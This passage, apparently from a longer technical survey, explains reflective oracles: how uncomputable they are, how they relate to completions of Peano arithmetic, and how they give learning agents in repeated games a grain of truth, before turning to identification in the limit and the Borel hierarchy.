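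For some finite sets of queries, a more concrete proof turns the search for consistent answers into a game. Suppose there are *n* queries, and the machines in them consult the oracle only about queries in the set, at most B times each. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with *n*(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives a consistent set of answers, so any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can find such answers. For the liar machine, with one query and one call to the oracle, the game has three players.

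The general proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues later proved that at least one is limit computable.

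## How uncomputable is a reflective oracle?

The fixed-point proof that reflective oracles exist leaves open whether any of them is in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and colleagues settled this in 2016 by constructing one that is limit computable, meaning that an ordinary program can output guesses that converge to the oracle's probability of answering 1 on any query. Other reflective oracles are far stronger than this one, and some are strictly weaker than a halting oracle.

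### Partial oracles and a finite test

The proof builds the oracle from finite pieces. We first list all queries in a computable order. A *k*-partial oracle covers only the first *k* queries and gives each a value, its probability of answering 1, which must be a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. For *k* = 1 the possible values are 0, 1/2 and 1. For *k* = 2 there are five possible values for each of two queries, so there are 25 partial oracles, and for *k* = 3 there are 729. (The paper counts two 1-partial oracles instead of three, but this slip doesn't affect the proof.)

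To test a *k*-partial oracle, we run the machines in the first *k* queries for *k* steps each. If a machine asks one of these queries and the partial oracle gives that query the value v, the machine receives a 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and a 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, where negative numbers count as 0. With the remaining probability, which allows for rounding errors, it stops without output. It also stops if it asks a later query. The 2016 paper subtracts only half as much, which is too little for one step of the proof, and Wyeth and colleagues use the larger amount.

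The partial oracle passes if it meets two conditions for each of the first *k* queries (M, p):

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p in the test, the value is 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p in the test, the value is 0.

A program can check this in finite time, because each run has at most *k* steps and involves finitely many coin tosses and oracle answers.

A (*k* + 1)-partial oracle extends a *k*-partial one if their values on each of the first *k* queries differ by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Along an infinite chain of extensions, the value on any of the first *k* queries can change by at most 2⁻ᵏ in total after level *k*, so every value converges.

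The liar machine, which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself, shows how the test works. Suppose its query, with threshold 1/2, is first on the list and it produces its output at step 10. Up to level 9, the test doesn't restrict the value v. At level 10, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − v − 1/1,024 and 0 with probability v − 1/1,024. If v is below 511/1,024, the first probability is above 1/2, so v would have to be 1. If v is above 513/1,024, the second probability is above 1/2, so v would have to be 0. Of the 1,025 possible values, only 511/1,024, 512/1,024 and 513/1,024 pass. At each later level, only the three values nearest to 1/2 pass, so the limit must be 1/2.

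### A search that settles

The search starts with a 1-partial oracle that passes the test, then looks for an extension that passes at level 2, and so on. If no extension passes, it goes back a level and tries the next candidate.

In the example, a search that tries small values first keeps v = 0 through level 9. No extension passes at level 10, so the search backtracks and tries larger values at earlier levels until it reaches the chain 0, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, …, 511/1,024. This chain rises as fast as the extension rule allows.

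The search can go on forever because an infinite chain exists. Rounding any reflective oracle's values on the first *k* queries to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, at each level *k*, gives such a chain. The test can only lose probability, so if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p in the test, it also does so with the real oracle. The real oracle must then answer 1 with certainty, and rounding leaves this value unchanged. The same holds for 0, so the rounded oracles pass at every level.

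The search abandons a candidate only after it has exhausted the extensions below it. Level 1 has finitely many candidates, and at least one begins an infinite chain, so the search eventually stays with one. The same argument then applies to level 2 and every later level.

The limit is a reflective oracle. As *k* grows, the output probabilities in the test rise to those of the machines running with the limiting oracle. If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p when it uses this oracle, then from some level on the test detects this and the value of the query (M, p) must be 1.

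Leike and colleagues describe their proof as constructive, but they obtain the infinite chain from the earlier existence theorem, whose proof uses the axiom of choice. A simpler theorem, Kakutani's in finite dimensions, would have been enough. If we consider only the first *k* queries and *k* steps of each machine, Kakutani's theorem in *k* dimensions gives consistent values for these queries, and rounding them gives a chain of length *k* that passes. The tree therefore has chains of every finite length, and since each node has finitely many branches, it also has an infinite chain by Kőnig's lemma.

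### Why failure has to be permanent

The search can safely discard a partial oracle only if further computation can't reverse the test's result. Leike and colleagues therefore use machines that read a string and output one next symbol. The conditional probability of each symbol is then lower semicomputable, so running the machine for longer never lowers the estimate of that probability.

The conditional probabilities of Solomonoff's prior don't have this property, because their approximations can also fall. An estimate might be 0.6 at one level and 0.4 at a later one. For a query with threshold 0.5, the test would at first require the value 1, although the correct value is 0. The search could then discard the right branch and never return to it.

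### Three definitions

The three main papers on reflective oracles use slightly different definitions.

| Paper | When may the answer be random? | Possible outputs | Existence proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) | Only at the crossover point | 0 and 1 | Fixed-point theorem |
| Leike and colleagues (2016) | Anywhere in the gap left by runs that never halt | 0 and 1 | Search that converges to an oracle |
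| Wyeth and colleagues (2024) | Only at the crossover points, one for each symbol | Any finite set of symbols | Both methods |

The looser 2016 definition makes completions less direct. For a machine that never halts, the oracle may answer every query with a fair coin toss. A binary search for the crossover point then converges to a random number between 0 and 1, and the completed probability is the average of that number, 1/2.

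With three or more symbols, the definition must also coordinate the crossover points. If a machine never halts, each symbol taken alone could have a crossover point of 0.9, but three such numbers don't form a probability distribution. Wyeth and colleagues require the crossover points to sum to 1 and add matching conditions to the finite test. With two symbols, their search yields a limit computable oracle with a single crossover point for each machine and input, which the 2016 construction doesn't guarantee.

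### Why a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle

Leike and colleagues also prove that no single machine can decide the halting problem for every choice of reflective oracle, even if it only has to be right with probability greater than 1/2.

Suppose some machine T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 for each program that halts, and 0 with probability greater than 1/2 for each program that doesn't. Let O be a limit computable reflective oracle. If we ask O whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 on a given program, O must give the correct answer with certainty. A machine with access to O could therefore decide the halting problem without any randomness. By the limit lemma, the machine could then estimate all of O's answer probabilities.

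This makes a new kind of liar machine possible. The machine estimates, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers 1 when queried about the machine itself with threshold 1/2. It outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Because the machine always halts and never randomizes, O's answer must match its output with probability 1. The estimate is therefore accurate enough to determine O's answer, and the machine outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction.

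(The printed statement is too weak. For programs that run forever, it requires only that T output 1 with probability less than 1/2. A machine that runs the given program and outputs 1 if it halts meets this condition without any oracle.)

The proof uses only the fact that O is limit computable, so no limit computable reflective oracle lets a machine decide the halting problem, but some other reflective oracles do. Let N be a machine that reads a number *n* and then runs forever. Since N never outputs anything, its crossover point for each *n* can be any number from 0 to 1. We can choose 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it doesn't. Wyeth and colleagues show that we can then choose the remaining answers so that the whole oracle is reflective. A machine with this oracle can decide whether program *n* halts by making a single query about N.

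We can encode any other set of numbers in the same way, including sets outside the arithmetical hierarchy. In Wyeth and colleagues' version of the result, every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle works for all measures, because there are uncountably many measures but only countably many machines.

Simpson distinguishes two ways to reduce one problem to another when each may have many solutions. In a strong reduction, one program turns every solution of the second problem into a solution of the first, while in a weak reduction the program may depend on the solution. The halting problem doesn't reduce to the problem of finding a reflective oracle in either sense, because there is a limit computable reflective oracle with which no program solves the halting problem.

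### Consistent guessing

Reflective oracles solve an easier problem than the halting problem. Given a program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever, we have to guess its output. The guess must be right if the program halts, and may be either 0 or 1 if it doesn't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named this the consistent guessing problem and asked whether it is strictly easier than the halting problem.

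No ordinary program can take any program that outputs 0 or 1 if it halts, and always return a guess at its output that is right whenever it halts. If one could, another program could compute the guess about itself and output the opposite. A halting oracle makes the task solvable, because we can first check whether the given program halts, then run it if it does and guess either value if it doesn't.

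We can ask a reflective oracle whether a machine that runs program *e* and returns its output will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must answer 1 if *e* outputs 1, and 0 if *e* outputs 0. If *e* runs forever, any answer is allowed.

The oracle may answer at random when *e* runs forever, so the guess can change if we repeat the query. To get a fixed guess, we can estimate to within 1/3 the probability that the oracle answers 1, and guess 1 if the estimate is above 1/2. It follows that no ordinary program can estimate the answer probabilities of any reflective oracle this accurately.

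Randomness alone is not enough to compute a complete set of consistent guesses. Simpson proves that the probability is 0 that any program can compute such a set from an infinite sequence of coin tosses.

Consistent guessing is strictly easier than the halting problem. Suppose one program could turn every set of consistent guesses into a halting oracle. We could then translate any machine with a halting oracle into one that uses consistent guesses instead, and the original would halt exactly if the translation halted with every set of consistent guesses. An ordinary program can confirm that the translation does this by discarding finite lists of guesses as programs contradict them, and waiting until the translation has halted on all the lists that remain. So an ordinary program could confirm halting for machines with a halting oracle. This is impossible, because the set of such machines that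 halt is the second jump, 0″, which is not recursively enumerable.

### Completing arithmetic

Logicians know the consistent guessing problem as the problem of completing Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. These axioms leave some sentences undecided, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For each sentence, a completion adds either it or its negation without introducing a contradiction, and no completion is computable.

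A completion of Peano arithmetic gives consistent guesses about what programs output. For each program *e*, we guess 1 if the completion contains the sentence "program *e* outputs 1", and 0 otherwise. Peano arithmetic proves this sentence if *e* outputs 1 and proves its negation if *e* outputs 0, so the guess is correct in both cases. If *e* runs forever, either guess is allowed.

Conversely, we can use consistent guesses to build a completion by going through all sentences in order. For each sentence, we write a program that looks for a contradiction from the axioms and our earlier choices, together with either the sentence or its negation. It outputs 1 if the negation leads to a contradiction first, and 0 if the sentence does. We add the sentence if the guess about this program is 1 and its negation if the guess is 0. If only one choice is consistent, the program halts and the guess is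 right. If both are consistent, the program runs forever and either guess will do.

Two sets have the same Turing degree if each is computable with the other as an oracle, and the degrees of the completions of Peano arithmetic are called PA degrees. *Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination* (Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare, 2010) gives several equivalent descriptions of them. One is that a set with such a degree can compute an infinite path through every infinite computable tree of 0s and 1s. Simpson notes that completing ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is exactly as hard as completing Peano arithmetic.

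The published bound for reflective oracles is limit computability, but combining the search tree from that work with these theorems gives a more exact answer. The chains of partial oracles that pass the test form a computable tree. A node can have more than two branches, but the number is computable, and Diamondstone and colleagues note that such a tree can be translated into a binary one. Any completion of Peano arithmetic can therefore compute an infinite chain, and so a reflective oracle. The one-line machine gives the converse, because the answer probabilities of any reflective oracle yield consistent guesses and hence a completion. Finding a reflective oracle is therefore exactly as hard as completing Peano arithmetic.

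### The low basis theorem

A set is low if its jump, the halting problem for machines that use it as an oracle, is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. The low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972, states that every infinite computable tree of 0s and 1s has a low infinite path.

The proof goes through all oracle programs in order and ensures that each one either halts on every remaining path or halts on none. For program *e*, we look at the strings in the tree for which *e* does not halt within *n* steps, where *n* is the string's length and the string supplies the oracle's answers.

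- If there are infinitely many such strings, we keep only those. Program *e* then runs forever on every remaining path.
- If there are finitely many, we leave the tree unchanged. Program *e* then halts on every remaining path.

To decide which case applies, we write a program that searches for a length at which no such string exists, and ask a halting oracle whether the program halts. At least one path remains after we have treated every program. We have then used the halting oracle to determine which programs halt with this path as their oracle, so the path is low.

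Applying the theorem to the tree of partial oracles gives a reflective oracle with a low sequence of approximations. Lowness is stronger than limit computability. The halting problem, for example, is limit computable but not low.

With a low reflective oracle, the agents of the previous section can act exactly optimally in their own class of environments and still be strictly less uncomputable than the halting problem. For some universal machines, even ε-optimal AIXI is as hard as the halting problem. These are different problems, however, because the two agents consider different classes of environments.

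### What all reflective oracles have in common

Wyeth and colleagues prove that every estimable measure is computable with every reflective oracle, and ask whether any other measure has this property. The proof of another theorem, in the paper by Diamondstone and colleagues, can be adapted to show that none does. That theorem states that for any uncomputable set, every infinite computable tree of 0s and 1s has a path that does not compute the set.

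Let ν be a measure that is not estimable. We again go through all oracle programs, this time to ensure that none of them estimates ν. If, for some value of ν, a program's estimate is missing or clearly wrong on infinitely many strings in the tree, we keep only those strings, and the program fails on every remaining path. Otherwise, for every value of ν and every precision, all long enough strings in the tree lead to nearly the same estimate. An ordinary program could find that estimate by searching the tree, so ν would be estimable, which contradicts our assumption. The first case must therefore apply to every program, and any path that remains gives a reflective oracle with which no program estimates ν.

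### Oracles with limited resources

The LessWrong post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes a computable version, which has to be right only about machines that halt within a time limit.

Giving each query its own time limit doesn't make a reflective oracle computable. A machine could simulate a long computation for a short time and, if the computation hadn't finished, query the oracle about a copy of itself with an exponentially longer limit. Each machine in this chain stays within its own limit, but together they give the result of any computation that halts, however long it takes.

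The post instead sets one limit for the whole chain, based on the length of the original input. The limit covers both running time and the length of queries, so only finitely many queries matter.

These oracles would still be powerful. The post argues that they can solve problems that require limited memory but possibly a very long time. A machine does a few steps of the computation, then passes the intermediate state to the next machine through a query. They can also find out whether any of a huge number of possible computations succeeds. A single query is enough to check whether a machine that runs one at random succeeds with probability above a threshold, which is set lower than the probability of picking any particular computation.

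The post suggests using such oracles to build a reflective version of AIXI*tl*, the computable variant of AIXI, but does not build one. It describes its results as very preliminary. A commenter points out that the proof that these oracles exist is not rigorous, but expects that it can be repaired.

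## What do reflective oracles achieve for learning agents in games?

Agents that share a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game, because each can query the oracle about the others' programs. Players who don't know each other's programs have to learn from experience. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the others' possible strategies, updates it after every round, and acts optimally given its current beliefs.

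Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied such players in 1993, in a game that repeats forever and where the players see all of each other's actions and know their own payoffs. They proved that play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This probability can be tiny. If it is 1/1,024, the player's predictions lose at most 10 bits over the whole game, compared with those of someone who knew the strategies from the start.

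The condition is hard to meet because the other players are learning too. The first player's prior has to cover the second player's best response to the second player's beliefs, which in turn have to cover the first player's best response. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class.

### Grim triggers and tit-for-tat

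Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The grim trigger strategy gₜ cooperates before step *t* if nobody has defected yet, and defects otherwise. The strategy g∞ never defects first.

Suppose both players' priors cover only grim triggers. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Until then, the only decision is when to defect first. So every best response is also a grim trigger, whatever the prior's weights. For example, a player who is sure that the opponent uses g₁₀ should use g₉ and defect one step earlier. Two Bayesian players with such priors either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

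Leike and colleagues point out that the class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. With the payoffs above, always cooperating against tit-for-tat is worth 0.6, always defecting is worth 0.55, and alternating between defecting and cooperating is worth 0.67. A player who is almost sure the opponent uses tit-for-tat should therefore alternate. But no grim trigger returns to cooperation, and tit-for-tat never defects first, so this best response is outside the class.

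We could add the alternating strategy to the class as well, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why such repairs may never end. Enlarging the class changes the opponent's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may again be outside the class.

Some classes avoid the regress but are of little use. A class that contains only one equilibrium strategy for each player trivially has a grain of truth, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive probability.

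The computable strategies are countable, but best responses to beliefs over them need not be computable. By Putnam's reasoning, every computable player of repeated Matching Pennies has a computable opponent that it never learns to beat. A best responder who cared only about the current round would learn to predict that opponent and win.

### A class with its own prior

Leike and colleagues found the first large class with a grain of truth in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the result as the solution to a longstanding open problem. Wyeth and colleagues give a fuller construction. Their class contains every strategy that a probabilistic machine can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. This includes all computable strategies, such as grim triggers, tit-for-tat and the alternating strategy.

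An algorithm can list the class by listing all probabilistic oracle machines, because the oracle completes each one to a proper strategy.

The next step combines the listed strategies into a single strategy ζ that can serve as a prior. If the weights are estimable and sum to 1, the weighted average of the strategies is in the class. Solomonoff's weights are only lower semicomputable and sum to less than 1, so the average's probabilities also sum to less than 1. As with Solomonoff's prior, its conditional probabilities may then lack converging lower bounds.

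Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a machine Q that refers to its own completion, which they call ζ. Let π(h) be the probability that strategy π takes the actions in a history h, given the percepts in it. After h, the machine Q takes action *a* with probability

Σ w(π) π(h*a*) / ζ(h),

where the sum runs over all strategies π in the class and w(π) is the weight of π. Q can approximate the numerator from below. It can estimate the denominator to any precision by querying the oracle about itself, without running itself. The quotient therefore has converging lower bounds, which are enough for Q to sample an action.

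Completing Q can only add probability, so ζ(*a* | h) is at least as large as this quotient. Multiplying by ζ(h) gives

ζ(h*a*) ≥ Σ w(π) π(h*a*).

So ζ dominates every strategy in the class, and it belongs to the class because it is the completion of a machine. A player who expects the opponent to act according to ζ will learn to predict any opponent in the class.

When a player's opponents in a computable game act according to ζ, a machine with the oracle can estimate the probabilities of everything the player might observe. It can then act optimally by comparing its actions through oracle queries, as in the one-shot case. This best response is therefore also in the class, so the prior has a grain of truth.

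A similar construction applies when players know each other's strategies from the start. Wyeth and colleagues use the recursion theorem to define all the players' machines together, so that each computes an optimal response to the others. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player would respond optimally even after histories that never occur.

### Bayesian players in a known game

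Wyeth and colleagues prove that the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem hold if each player in a computable, infinitely repeated game uses ζ as the prior for every opponent and responds optimally. The theorem then implies that, for every ε > 0, with probability 1, the players eventually act almost exactly as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

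The 2016 paper already stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies this kind of convergence, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, it did not prove the claim or explicitly construct the required class of strategies. It also said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. In *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, Wyeth describes the group's paper, which is dated 2024 and appeared in 2025, as essentially a journal version of the 2016 paper, though no journal had published the new version at the time.

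The players do not aim for an equilibrium. In an example from Wyeth and colleagues, a player of rock, paper, scissors has seen the opponent mostly choose rock. A Bayesian player would choose paper, while the equilibrium strategy would choose each option with equal probability. Equilibrium play arises only because the opponent is also learning.

In repeated Matching Pennies, players who discount the future heavily end up choosing each side with a probability of about 1/2. They can randomize because the best response in the class uses the oracle to break ties, and the oracle may do so at random. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response as well, but the class need not contain it.

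A grain of truth guarantees correct predictions only for histories that can occur in play. A player may remain wrong forever about how others would react to an action that nobody takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts Kalai and Lehrer's proof that, in repeated games where everyone sees all actions, such errors do not prevent the observed play from matching a Nash equilibrium. The result may not hold when players see only part of what happens.

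### Two impossibility theorems

Before 2016, several theorems had suggested that no large class could have a grain of truth. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in repeated games such as Matching Pennies, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class is closed under simple changes to its strategies, such as renaming the actions.
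- For some fixed ε > 0, every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions to which the random strategy gives a probability above ε.
- Each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

The oracle class fails the condition about deterministic counterparts. We list all oracle machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and call the two actions 0 and 1. One strategy in the class asks the oracle at each step *t* whether Tₜ would choose 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then takes action 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any deterministic strategy in the class is carried out by some machine Tₖ. At step *k*, the oracle's answer about Tₖ is certain, so our strategy certainly takes the action Tₖ does not, and Tₖ cannot be its deterministic counterpart.

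In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a theorem about games whose payoffs include small random perturbations drawn from a continuous distribution. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. The perturbations make the probability of such a tie 0, so rational players act deterministically. If they learned to predict each other, the losing player would switch actions, so with probability 1 they fail to learn.

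Wyeth and colleagues require games to be computable, which rules out arbitrary real perturbations. There are only countably many computable games, so a continuous distribution assigns the whole set probability 0, and both theorems can therefore be true. The oracle can also create exact ties between actions, because the mixture includes machines that sometimes never halt, and how the oracle completes them affects the exact value of each action.

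### Why Bayesian players can fail in an unknown game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules and their own payoffs, so they can work out what they would win against a predicted action. A player who doesn't know the game must also learn what its own actions do. A grain of truth is not enough for such a player, because it may never try the actions it needs to learn about.

Leike and colleagues give an example with Matching Pennies. The first player, who wins if the sides match, repeats heads, heads, tails forever. The second always plays heads. The first player therefore wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second 1/3. Either could win every round by changing strategy, the first by always playing heads and the second by playing the opposite of the first player's predictable next move.

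Both players can still be Bayes-optimal if they have what Leike and Hutter call dogmatic priors. Such a prior gives the true environment positive probability, but it gives very high probability to environments in which any deviation from a particular computable policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. If a player expects to win 1/3 of the rounds by continuing and almost none after a deviation, it never deviates. Everything it observes then fits both the true game and the imagined punishment, so its belief in the punishment never weakens.

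No general convergence theorem for Bayesian players in unknown games is therefore possible without further assumptions about their priors.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling avoids this trap by acting on hypotheses chosen at random. At the start of each phase, the agent does the following:

1. It draws one environment at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. It follows an optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, set as in BayesExp by thresholds εₜ that tend to 0.
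3. It updates its beliefs on everything it has observed and begins again.

Suppose a player with a dogmatic prior assigns a total probability of 1/1,000 to environments in which deviating is harmless and profitable. A Bayes-optimal player would never deviate, but a Thompson sampler would deviate in about one phase in a thousand. If it won a single round after deviating, it would rule out the hypothesis of permanent punishment.

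Leike and colleagues use an earlier proof that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected difference between the optimal value and the agent's value tends to 0 in every environment of the class. This standard allows a randomized agent to keep exploring, as long as exploration that lowers its value becomes less and less likely. Both values are measured from the agent's current situation onward, so an agent that falls into a trap while exploring still counts as optimal if it does the best it can there.

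In a game, each player's environment consists of the rules and the other players. If everyone uses Thompson sampling and the same reflective oracle, each player's environment belongs to the class of environments that the player considers. Each player's expected loss therefore tends to 0. If the expected loss is 0.001, for instance, the chance of a loss of 0.1 or more is at most 1%. So for every ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1.

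The players need not know the game, or even that other players exist. The table compares this result with the one for Bayesian players.

| | Bayesian players | Thompson samplers |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Known, infinitely repeated | Any computable game, unknown |
| What players see | All actions | Only their own percepts |
| Exploration | None beyond what seems best | Random |
| Result | Play approaches that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | Each strategy becomes an ε-best response with probability tending to 1 |

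If the shared oracle is limit computable, the strategies in both columns are too. A single set of limit computable Thompson samplers converges in every computable game, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The equilibrium is also weaker than a subgame perfect one, because the players may respond badly after histories they have never seen.

Thompson sampling requires more of the prior than the Bayesian result does. The prior's weights must be estimable with the oracle, and they must sum to 1 because an agent that samples from weights with a smaller sum may never select an environment.

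### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also be uncertain about its own future behavior. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which has one mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies. It picks the next action that looks best assuming it will afterwards act as its self-model predicts, rather than planning a whole series of actions.

The self-model can become accurate only if the class of policies contains the agent's actual policy. Catt and colleagues assumed this without giving an example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle are an example, by the same reasoning as for games.

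Accurate self-prediction does not guarantee good decisions. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes an agent that is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island. Once in the water, it could either swim or let itself sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent believes there is only a 40% chance that it would swim, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

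*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that Self-AIXI, and any similar agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, can fail in this way. For some universal machines and some computable environments, the agent never converges to a best response, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that a condition ruling this out would hold for all reasonable classes.

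Planning whole sequences would get the swimmer across, but an agent that plans this way can fail when something corrupts its actions. Wyeth considers a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms does this. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep entering these rooms, planning to behave properly. Wyeth's "self-reflective AIXI" applies Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle to the entire sequence of actions and percepts, so it can learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms and stay out of them.

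With a reflective oracle, this agent can learn to predict its own actions, which would otherwise lie outside the class of sequences it can learn. Wyeth also argues that, with the oracle, the agent's joint prior and Self-AIXI's two separate priors differ by at most a constant factor, so either agent can learn what the other assumes.

Wyeth's post also presents a theorem that such an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own decision rule. A later note in the post marks the theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't expect to take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

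### Learning about others from one's own choices

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) develops a similar idea for games. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its environment, and they treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents.

An agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. It believes with probability *p* that its opponent is a copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects the opponent to toss a fair coin. Its expected payoff is 0.6*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) for cooperating and 0.1*p* + 0.55(1 − *p*) for defecting, so cooperating is better if *p* is greater than 1/3.

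Learning agents of this kind converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions, and its observations agree with those beliefs as closely as desired. Different agents may still disagree about what would have happened if they had acted differently, unless additional conditions rule this out.

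The paper gives its agents a grain of truth in two ways. Agents with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite horizon and start from different priors. Agents with the paper's own oracle must all share one prior and plan over a finite horizon, but they still converge if they plan further and more accurately over time. In an online discussion of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Wyeth places this oracle halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

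### Must all players share one oracle?

The main objection to these results is that every player has to use the same reflective oracle, as in one-shot games. If an opponent uses a different one, its strategy may be outside the learning player's class, and the player's prior then lacks a grain of truth.

Wyeth and colleagues suggest that members of a common culture might share an oracle. They also point out that a self-predictive agent can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The environment doesn't need access to the oracle as long as it belongs to the agent's class, which includes every computable environment.

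Another reply is that the oracle may represent how real agents stop reasoning about each other's reasoning, as they eventually must because their computing power is limited. Wyeth and colleagues see reflective oracles as one possible model of this, and consider the oracles' limit computability a reason to find the model at least distantly plausible. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth regards them as a reasonable model for agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence.

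The convergence proof for Bayesian players needs slightly less than a shared oracle. Two players can have different oracles if each can use its own to estimate the other oracle's answer probabilities. Each can then simulate any machine that uses the other oracle, so both have the same class of strategies and both priors contain a grain of truth. Many pairs of oracles do not meet this condition. For example, one reflective oracle may encode the halting problem while another is too weak to solve it. The player with the weaker oracle may then face strategies to which its prior gives no weight.

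## How are inductive problems themselves ranked by complexity?

Whether an agent can learn something from observation depends on the question as well as the agent. However many black ravens we see, the next one may be white, so even a reasoner with unlimited computing power cannot become certain by observation that all ravens are black. The quantifier levels that rank sets of numbers also rank such questions by what a learner can establish from an endless stream of data.

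### Identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked which classes of languages a learner can identify from examples alone. A language here is a recursively enumerable set of strings, which we can encode as numbers. The learner knows the class but not which of its languages it has to identify. It receives an endless list of the language's members, in any order and possibly with repetitions, but is never told which strings are not in the language. After each item, it guesses a program that lists the language.

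The learner identifies a language in the limit if, for every such list, its guesses eventually settle on one correct program. It identifies a class if it identifies every language in the class.

The class of all nonempty finite sets of numbers is learnable. The learner can always guess the set of numbers it has seen so far. Once the list has included every member, the guess is correct and never changes again.

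If we add the set of all natural numbers to this class, no learner can identify the enlarged class. Suppose some learner could. Then there is a finite list σ after which its guess never changes, whatever numbers follow. Otherwise we could list 0, then some numbers that make the guess change, then 1, then more numbers that make it change, and so on. This would list all natural numbers without the guesses ever settling.

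Since the learner identifies the set of all numbers, its guess after σ must be that set. But the numbers in σ form a finite set, which is also in the class. If we list this finite set by starting with σ and then repeating its members forever, the learner keeps wrongly guessing the set of all numbers.

This proof assumes nothing about how the learner arrives at its guesses, so it also applies to learners that no computer could run. Dana Angluin found the general condition in 1980. Each language L in a learnable class must have a "tell-tale", a finite subset of L that is not contained in any proper subset of L in the class. The set of all numbers has no tell-tale here, because all of its nonempty finite subsets are in the class. For ideal learners the condition is also sufficient, and *The tolerant learning hierarchy for c.e. sets* (Cipriani, Ritter and San Mauro, 2026) extends it to learners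 that may make certain errors. For computable learners, a program must also be able to list the tell-tales.

### Hypotheses as sets of data streams

Kevin Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) applies this approach to hypotheses in general. A data stream is an infinite sequence of observations, encoded as numbers, and a hypothesis is the set of all data streams on which it is true. A method reads longer and longer beginnings of the stream, and after each one it outputs 1 for "true", 0 for "false" or ? for "no verdict yet".

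*The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) defines several standards of success. A method must meet the standard on every possible stream.

| Standard | What the method does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Verify with certainty | Gives 1 as its first verdict if the hypothesis is true, and no verdict otherwise | Σ1 |
| Refute with certainty | Gives 0 as its first verdict if the hypothesis is false, and no verdict otherwise | Π1 |
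| Verify in the limit | Outputs 1 forever from some stage on, exactly if the hypothesis is true | Σ2 |
| Refute in the limit | Outputs 0 forever from some stage on, exactly if the hypothesis is false | Π2 |

A hypothesis that is both verifiable and refutable with certainty is decidable with certainty (Δ1). One that is both verifiable and refutable in the limit is decidable in the limit (Δ2).

For ideal methods, inductive problems are ranked by the Borel hierarchy, which classifies sets of streams. A set is open if every stream in it has a finite beginning that occurs only in streams in the set. "Some raven is not black" is open, because the observations up to the first non-black raven prove it true. A set is closed if its complement is open.

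The open sets form level Σ1 and the closed sets form Π1. A Σn+1 set is a union of countably many Πn sets, and a Πn+1 set is the complement of a Σn+1 set. Countable unions correspond to "there is" and countable intersections to "for all", so a set of streams is Borel Σn exactly when we can define it with *n* alternating quantifiers over numbers, beginning with "there is", followed by a condition on a finite initial segment of the stream.

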